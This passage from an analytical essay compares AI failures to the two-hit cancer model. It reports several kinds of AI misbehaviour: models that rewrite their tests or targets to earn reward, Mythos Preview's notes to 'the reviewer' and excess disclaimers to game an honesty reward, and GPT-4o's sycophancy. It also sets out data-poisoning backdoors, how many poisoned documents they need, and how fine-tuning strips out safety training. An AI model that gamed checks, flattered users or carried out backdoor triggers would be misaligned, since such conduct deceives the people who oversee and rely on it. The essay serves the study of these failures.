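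The study divides the joint effect by the sum of the single effects, as in the last column of the table above. The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Of 5,000 effects of triple removals, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and 7 were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the network has massive redundancy and no synergy, although the seven larger effects are exceptions.

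In this study, "redundancy" means nearly the opposite of what it means for RB1. The two copies of RB1 would give a ratio far above 1, which is synergy by Kendiukhov's definition. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses the word as Kendiukhov does. In one of its models, removing attention heads and selected neurons together had an effect 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy.

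A ratio below 1 means that the damage from one removal includes some of the damage from another. This would happen if two features carried overlapping information, or if one feature acted through the next in a chain. Breaking a chain at any link stops the same signal, so if all the effects were equal, the ratio would be 1/2 for two links and 1/3 for three. Chains are quite possible here because the features in each of Kendiukhov's groups came from layers 0, 5 and 11 of the network. Unlike a backup, each added link gives the chain another place to fail. The ratio also falls if two features push a third in opposite directions, because the study adds the sizes of the single effects without their signs.

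Overlap between pairs of features could explain the drop from 0.74 to 0.59, so the drop doesn't show that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1 in the same direction, and each pair has a joint effect of 1.48 (0.74 × 2). Each pair then overlaps by 0.52. If the three features have no further interaction, their joint effect is 3 − (3 × 0.52) = 1.44, and the ratio is 1.44 / 3 = 0.48, which is lower than the 0.59 Kendiukhov found.

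The results do not rule out two-hit protection in Geneformer's final output, because the triple-removal experiments measured only internal features. Measuring only pRB would miss the protection in RB1 for the same reason. But dormant spares look rare at the level Kendiukhov examined. In a separate experiment on 4,065 features of one layer, removing a single feature clearly affected later features in all but eight cases.

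### Whether safety behaviour has a backup

Refusing dangerous requests is among the behaviours developers would most like to protect against a single fault, but recent studies mostly find that it depends on a small part of the network. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that current models rely too heavily on a small subset of attention heads. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a similar concentration in heads and neurons, largely separate from the parts that support general ability. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several earlier studies that agree.

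By the double-removal test, this is a one-hit system if the damage is in the right place, because E1 is already large. The loss would be obvious in a test of refusals, but a developer who tested only general abilities might see almost no change.

These studies searched for the most important parts and disabled them as a group, so they provide little evidence about accidental damage. A network with a few critical parts can tolerate most random losses because they usually affect other parts. Disabling the critical parts together also doesn't show whether some of them back up others.

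Several research groups have tried to spread refusal across more neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) and *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) disable the neurons that currently dominate refusal while training continues, so that other neurons have to learn the same behaviour. *No Single Neuron of Failure* also disables other neurons at random to keep refusal from concentrating again. This random disabling is a form of dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected had accidentally produced GPT-2's backups.

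*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested another training method on four models. After training, the models' refusals were much more robust to the loss of safety-related neurons, and losing those neurons hurt performance on ordinary tasks more than before. The second effect could be useful because damage is harder to overlook when it also makes ordinary answers worse.

Spreading refusal over more neurons may not create a two-hit system. If each neuron contributes a small share, every loss weakens refusal slightly, much as falling PTEN levels gradually raise the risk of cancer. If some neurons can fully replace others, the first loss becomes a latent fault, so refusal would be more robust but checking for such faults would matter more.

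Neither arrangement would help if the model failed to recognise a request as dangerous, just as GPT-2's backup heads are no use without the signal from earlier layers. All the neurons also belong to one set of weights, and later fine-tuning can change many of them at once.

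## Faults inherited from a base model: poisoned data and later fine-tuning

Many developers take a base model, a set of weights that another organisation has already trained, and fine-tune it for their own purpose instead of pretraining a language model themselves. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 834,963 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, and identified nearly 50,000 whose makers had adapted an existing model by training only a small number of weights.

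A fault in a base model resembles a germline mutation because every model built from that base inherits it. A fault that arises when one company fine-tunes its own version is more like a somatic mutation because it affects only that version and anything built from it.

A fine-tuned model can inherit a fault from its base model, much as a carrier inherits a faulty copy of RB1. But the carrier's cells also have a working copy of the gene as a backup, whereas a base model has only one set of weights. Anything that suppresses the fault has to be another part of the network, later safety training or a separate program.

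The fault can also begin earlier, in the training data. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Common Crawl, a single archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the available documents in one major training collection and all of those in two others. Base models from competing companies could therefore have the same fault. The paper estimates that text planted on a public web page has only a 0.13% chance of ending up in such a collection, but the web has billions of pages.

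### Medical errors that benchmarks missed

Planting false or harmful text in training data is called poisoning. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset. Models trained on the dataset were more likely to repeat medical errors when just 0.001% of its tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, were replaced with medical misinformation. Their scores on the usual medical benchmarks still matched those of models trained on clean data.

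Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the rise in harmful answers at 4.8%. The technology news site TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the poisoned models' answers contained incorrect information. Clean models evidently make some of these mistakes too, so poisoning seems to explain only part of the 7%. At higher doses, where 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen topic was false, the models also gave more harmful answers about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

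Nothing in these models compensated for the damage. They gave worse answers, and the benchmarks failed to detect it.

Alber's group got much better results from a separate check, which compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The group also reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The two figures imply that about one in five alarms was false.

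NYU Langone, the hospital where the project's leader works, notes that the checker does not depend on any particular model. Poisoned training data therefore cannot disable it unless the same false claims also get into the database.

A poisoned model with a working checker is a reasonable counterpart to a cell with one hit. If 7% of the model's answers are harmful and the checker misses 8.1% of those, about 6 harmful answers in every 1,000 reach the user (0.07 × 0.081). If the checker breaks and stops catching anything, 70 in every 1,000 do, about 12 times as many, even though the model is no worse.

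### A few hundred documents

Poisoned data can also create a backdoor, a fault that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data this takes. Researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

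The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few for any of them. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents were still enough. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. All the models produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

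The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely changed.

A developer who estimates the risk from the percentage of poisoned data could therefore be badly wrong. If a fixed share of web pages contains the same poison, a dataset 20 times larger will contain 20 times as many poisoned pages. A larger model trained on that dataset would then be more likely to pass the threshold, even though the percentage of poisoned pages is the same.

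However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a second experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a product.

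In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They then trained each model on clean data, including safety examples, to act as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's chosen command.

The backdoor survived later fine-tuning. With one kind of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A different trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The largest model's average benchmark score after pretraining was 58.5% with the poisoned data and 58.3% without it.

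Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, using the weaker trigger and a single training run. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The threshold of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of backdoor.

Untargeted damage is easier to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the training text and found that the models predicted clean text steadily worse as that share rose. The shares were generally larger than in studies of backdoors. An attacker can avoid this decline by choosing a fault that leaves normal performance intact.

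### Backups and missing triggers

A faulty model can look healthy because something else compensates for the fault, or because nobody has yet entered the trigger. Only the first situation resembles a carrier's healthy cell. A model with a backdoor may have no protection, in which case the first person to enter the trigger gets the full effect.

Developers need different tests for compensated faults and backdoors. They can expose a compensated fault by switching off the backup, but this will not reveal a backdoor unless the test includes the trigger, which they may not know.

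Harm in a compensated system depends on how often the backup fails, whereas harm from a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears. The trigger might appear by chance once in a billion requests, but an attacker who knows it can enter it at will, which brings the probability close to one. A backdoored model may also behave normally again as soon as the trigger is gone, while the loss of both copies of RB1 is permanent.

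Some backdoors don't respond to their trigger until the model has had further training. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor rarely appeared straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format. The fine-tuning added an ability that the existing fault required, rather than breaking a backup. The human stem cells with two faulty copies of RB1 were similar in one respect, because their cell cycle looked normal until they began to form a retina.

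Harmless data can even help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

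Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the name and the number task always occur together in the first dataset. Training tends to link the hidden preference for German to the task, so the preference has no effect in ordinary conversation. The extra lists contain the same task without the preference, which leaves the name as the best remaining predictor of it. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30% poisoned data and disappeared when all the data was poisoned.

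A company could therefore test a dataset by itself, find no effect and sell it in good faith to a customer whose own clean data would trigger the fault. The two-hit model doesn't cover this case, because the second dataset isn't damaged.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Loss of safety training is a better candidate for a second hit. A base model can learn from its pretraining data how to answer dangerous requests. Safety training teaches the model to refuse them, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new examples are harmless.

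*SafeTune* (2026) describes a medical assistant made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 87.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards it refused 57.5%, so the share it did not refuse more than tripled. Its score on medical questions fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%.

Much less data can be enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that at first complied with none of the harmful requests in a test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with more than half, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence for possible reasons, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and that it depends on a small share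 of the weights. Dependence on a small share of the weights would fit the studies in which disabling a few attention heads or neurons removed most refusals.

The size of the loss varies widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two medical models derived from the same Llama parent. The parent scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe answers, and the derived models scored 4.8 and 61.2. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and found that results could differ between runs that used the same data and settings but different random starting conditions.

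Fine-tuning does not always do serious damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless datasets caused comparatively modest losses of safety in its tests. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made some models less safe and others safer. The improved models belonged to the UltraMedical family, as did the one that scored 61.2 in the other study. Whether a safeguard has survived may depend a good deal on which requests the testers use.

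These losses are mostly partial, so they resemble a drop in PTEN more than the loss of a copy of RB1. It is also unclear what the first hit would be, since the studies began with ordinary released models, not poisoned ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training that included safety examples left the backdoor in place, so the safety training was not a backup against that fault, and losing it later would probably make little difference. A full two-hit sequence would require a fault in the base model that safety training suppresses and later fine-tuning releases. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

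The loss is sometimes easy to reverse. *SafeTune* recovered much of the medical model's lost safety in under five seconds by blending its weights, layer by layer, with those of a safer version. The model's medical score hardly changed.

### A thousand derived models

Suppose a base model does have a fault that a safeguard holds back, and developers derive 1,000 models from it. Each model has a 0.3% chance of losing the safeguard during fine-tuning, independently of the others. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.003 = 3, and the probability that none of the models fails is

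0.997^1,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

These are the same numbers that Knudson's model gives for tumours in a carrier. Almost every derived model is safe, but there is a 95% chance that at least one in the group fails.

If the base model had neither fault, each derived model would have to acquire both on its own to fail. With a 0.3% chance of each, the expected number of failures would be 1,000 × 0.003², or 0.009. The inherited fault makes failures about 333 times as common.

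The 0.3% figure is only an illustration, and the measurements above suggest that it is far too low for safety training. If each derived model had a 30% chance of losing the safeguard, we would expect about 300 failures, and there would be practically no chance of having none. Developers deliberately fine-tune every derived model, so a second hit is probably far more common among these models than among a carrier's cells, where it is rare.

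Independence is an even weaker assumption. Derived models often use the same datasets and training methods, so one bad recipe can affect many of them. Suppose the 1,000 models come from ten recipes, with 100 models each, and each recipe has a 0.3% chance of removing the safeguard from every model that uses it. The average is still three failures, but the outcomes are completely different:

| How the models fail | Average failures | Chance of no failures | Average failures if there are any |
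|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 5% | About 3 |
| In ten groups of 100 | 3 | 97% | About 101 |
| All together | 3 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when models fail in groups. If failures are independent, 1,000 models without a failure are good evidence that each model's risk is below 0.3%. But if the models fail together in ten groups, we would expect to see no failures 97% of the time even at a risk of 0.3%.

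Real models probably fall somewhere in between. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* ranks the most common model families, tuning methods and datasets on Hugging Face, so developers do share components, although that doesn't prove that their models fail together. Training runs with identical settings still differ, which suggests that chance also plays some part. Some losses are deliberate. The public models in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) include some whose makers had intentionally removed the refusals, and no calculation based on random hits can predict how many people will do that.

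The number of faulty models can also be a poor measure of harm, because some models have far more users than others. Suppose 999 of the derived models have 100 users each and one has 10 million. If each model has a 0.3% chance of failure, the expected number of affected users is about 30,300, and 30,000 of these come from the popular model. Usually the popular model works and failures in the others affect about 300 people on average, but if it fails, 10 million people have a faulty model. By contrast, a second hit in a retina starts a tumour in one child and cannot spread to other carriers.

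Fixing the base model does not fix models already derived from it, because each has its own copy of the fault. If developers find an inherited fault in one model, they need to trace its parent and test the other descendants, much as doctors offer testing to a carrier's relatives.

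## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new reward weakens an old restraint

A model can become harmful without an attacker, poisoned data or a broken component. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's short statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the company trained and reviewed the update.

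### The release and the rollback

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

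OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Complaints started immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

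### How an intact reward can lose

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how the primary reward could lose its influence. A user asks what ChatGPT thinks of a weak business plan. The primary reward scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5. OpenAI then adds two rewards based on what users like, and each scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

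With one new reward at 20% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins:

- Candid: (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.72
- Flattering: (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58

With both new rewards at 20% each, it loses:

- Candid: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64
- Flattering: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.66

The primary reward still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher. Each addition cuts the candid answer's overall lead by 0.16, so an engineer who tested either one alone would still see the candid answer score higher.

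How much the model's behaviour changes also depends on how hard the training pursues reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a standard form of RLHF that maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. A number β sets the balance, and a larger β means a stronger pursuit of reward. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the difference in their rewards). If the model can give only these two answers and starts out flattering 25% of the time, the results are:

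| New rewards added | Candid answer's lead | Flattery after gentle training (β = 10) | Flattery after strong training (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.6% | Almost 0% |
| One | 0.14 | 7.6% | Almost 0% |
| Two | −0.02 | 29% | 71% |

Flattery rises gradually over the two changes when training is gentle, but when training is strong, the first change has almost no visible effect and the second looks like a sudden failure, even though both changes are the same size. Testing each change alone is therefore least informative when training is strongest.

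The example assumes that users reward flattery, and the evidence for that is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared pairs of AI answers. The share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

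But the dataset with the 8.6-point gap, Chatbot Arena, is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's feedback buttons because its votes come from ordinary users. When those users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In the dataset with the 1.5-point gap, recruited annotators in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. So the harm from a feedback reward depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they are talking about.

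OpenAI blamed the combination of changes and did not single out the buttons. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more definite. It reports that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

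User memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Why the reviews did not stop the release

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI had already instructed them to avoid sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

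The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on deliberate misuse. They also included questions about suicide and health. Flattery can harm a well-meaning user who asks about something else, such as whether to quit a job.

Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to catching the problem. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the decision-makers had a clearer warning than OpenAI's account suggests. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because its results with users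 were good.

Those results came from an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new training reward also came from those clicks, so the test largely measured what OpenAI had trained the model to maximise.

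A check of this kind can favour the fault rather than just miss it. In the invented example, users score the flattering answer at 0.9 and the candid one at 0.4, so a more flattering model gets a better test result. If 10 of every 100 updates are too flattering, and the A/B test favours 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, it approves 9 flattering updates and 54 others. Flattering updates then make up 14% of those approved (9/63), compared with 10% before the test. A good result should therefore have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious of sycophancy, even if it was good evidence that users enjoyed the product.

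To correct this, OpenAI needed information that the reward did not contain, such as an expert's judgement of whether the model should have disagreed with the user. The testers' doubts were a rough form of this information. More participants would not have helped, because a larger sample measures approval more precisely without showing whether it is deserved.

The A/B test also doesn't explain why so many people disliked the released model. One possible reason is that compliments can be pleasant at first but become irritating when repeated over many answers. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

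### A smaller dose and a missing safeguard

The update does not fit the two-hit model. OpenAI would have had to lose a working restraint in training and then a working test that could have caught the result, and it lost neither. The primary reward still favoured better answers but had less influence. This is closer to haploinsufficiency, where a cell makes too little of a working protein. That comparison is also loose, because the restraint can keep its strength while the incentive against it grows, much as excess CDK4 overrides healthy pRB.

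OpenAI had never had a deployment test for sycophancy, so this safeguard was missing from the start rather than disabled. A carrier's cell still has one working copy of RB1 after the first hit, but OpenAI had no second safeguard designed to catch sycophancy.

The expert testers were a partial exception, since their doubts could have prevented the release if the company had acted on them. Testers can prevent a faulty release only if they notice the fault and the company acts on their warning, so the chance of preventing it is the product of those two chances. If testers notice 80% of such faults and the company acts on a quarter of their warnings, it stops only 20% of the faulty releases.

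The restraint had probably been weakening before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March OpenAI's leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman, the chief executive, later wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. One of those updates was the March version. OpenAI restored it after withdrawing the April one, and kept it because the company did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

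User approval had influenced earlier training as well. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. So the rollback probably removed the latest increase in sycophancy and left the earlier ones in place. This gradual increase fits a dosage effect much better than two separate hits. The earlier changes went unnoticed because OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy at release, and there is no sign that another safeguard was compensating for them.

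### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

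Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, doubted that a missing test was the whole problem. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. Georgetown Law pointed to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to reports that the company had cut the time for safety testing. These may have made a mistake more likely, but no public evidence directly connects them to the missing test. Georgetown Law's stronger objection is that, by July 2025, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

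The first detailed results came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new training reward based on a score for how sycophantic each answer was. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

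These are large improvements, but the evaluation may again have used the same signal as the training. If the same automated grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid whatever that grader recognises as flattery. OpenAI does not say whether the graders were different. Georgetown Law had already reported experts' warnings that sycophancy might become more skilful and harder to detect.

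A grader's instructions can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with graders whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

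Some outside evidence also supports the claim that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. However, detecting distress is a different skill from disagreeing with a user.

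Pressure to please users continued. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. He believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. OpenAI finally announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because it had found the potential harm difficult to contain, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

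A later release tested OpenAI's promise to take warnings seriously even when results with users look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, gives results from difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy in 9.9% of its answers, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

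That was a better reason than the company had in April 2025, because the new online test checked for bad answers instead of counting approval. The online test could still miss rare failures that the simulated conversations were designed to provoke. The August report includes scores for emotional reliance on the chatbot but none for sycophancy, so it does not show whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

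## Flawed reinforcement learning environments at Anthropic, 2026

In reinforcement learning, an environment consists of a practice task, the instructions, files and tools the model needs to attempt it, and a grader that turns the result into a reward. An automatic grader checks only part of what the developer wants, such as whether a program passes its tests, so training can reward a model for passing the tests without writing a working program.

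*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment with this flaw. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. It earns the full reward whether it solves the puzzle, changes the target to a number it can reach, or rewrites the test to always report success. A separate check, not used in training, compares each answer with the original puzzle so the researchers can see which are correct.

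### How training finds a rare cheat

Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 10,000. The cheat always passes, while honest attempts often fail, so each training update makes cheating a little more likely. If the odds of cheating rise by 10% per update, then after n updates they are

(1/9,999) × 1.1^n.

| Updates | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
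| 75 | 11% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 125 | 94% |

After 50 updates, a developer who read 20 attempts would still miss the cheat about four times out of five. After another 50, the cheat appears in most attempts. Making the cheat rarer at the start delays its spread only slightly. A cheat that begins in 0.01% of attempts reaches half of all attempts about 48 updates later than one that begins in 1%.

Reinforcement learning differs from Knudson's model mainly in that selection begins with the first cheat that earns reward. In Knudson's model, mutations arise whether or not they benefit the cell, and selection begins only with the second hit. In the growth model of Shonkwiler and colleagues, only about 16 in every million retinal cells of a non-carrier have lost one copy of RB1 after 22 doublings, because losing one copy gives a cell no advantage.

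The flaw in the grader is usually an accident, much like a mutation. But unlike a mutation rate, the chance that a model will exploit the flaw changes during training. If a model cheats in one of every 10,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include some cheating (the chance of none is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000), and training then makes cheating more common.

Real training is less regular than the table. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that when a share p of attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). If cheating is the only way to succeed, a cheat that occurs once in 10,000 attempts gets a weight of about 100, compared with 1 for a cheat that occurs half the time.

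But a rare cheat gets this large weight only when it occurs, so its average effect is p times the weight, or √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.01 when the cheat occurs in one attempt in 10,000 and 0.5 when it occurs in one in two. The strength of the training signal varies with p in the same way in *Goldilocks RL* (2026). A rare cheat may therefore spread slowly for a long time and then take over quickly.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded the first step at which at least half the attempts cheated in 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The same starting model also gave very different results depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one, and results differed even between runs with identical settings.

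Developers can influence when cheating begins. Deng and colleagues trained a simulator on ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the typical onset of cheating in a larger model with an error of about 11%. They then used it to reorder the same problems, and the model trained almost twice as long before cheating took over.

A fall in cheating is not a reliable sign of recovery. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that tried to cheat and failed, went back to solving problems honestly, and later cheated successfully.

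### A few cheating examples and a faulty grader

To get examples for fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts at their puzzle from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. The filter could not remove them because it relied on the same faulty test.

They then trained several models with that test as the grader. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, come close to a two-hit pattern:

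| Examples before reinforcement learning | Cheating after training with the faulty grader |
|---|---|
| None | Did not learn to cheat |
| With 1.2% cheating examples | 96% of attempts |
| With the cheating examples removed | Close to zero |

The bad examples alone also had almost no visible effect. The model's cheating rate was near zero when reinforcement learning began, so it would have looked normal to a developer who tested it then.

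The mechanism differs from the loss of RB1, however, because the examples taught the model a behaviour that the faulty grader then rewarded, rather than disabling a backup. The number of faults needed also varied between models. Two of the eight learned to cheat without any examples, while Llama 3.1 8B did not cheat even with both faults.

The amount of cheating in the training data also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The sharp rise in cheating came later with 5% than with the higher shares. They conclude that the share of bad examples matters for these models, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors take a near-constant number. But the number of cheats rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

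### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes similar problems in training its Claude models. In February the company noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes in other tasks too. It had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a saved copy that had not yet learned the behaviour.

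This repair works only if developers notice the problem in time. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than staff could check them and filter out or fix the flawed ones. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide how it reaches its decisions.

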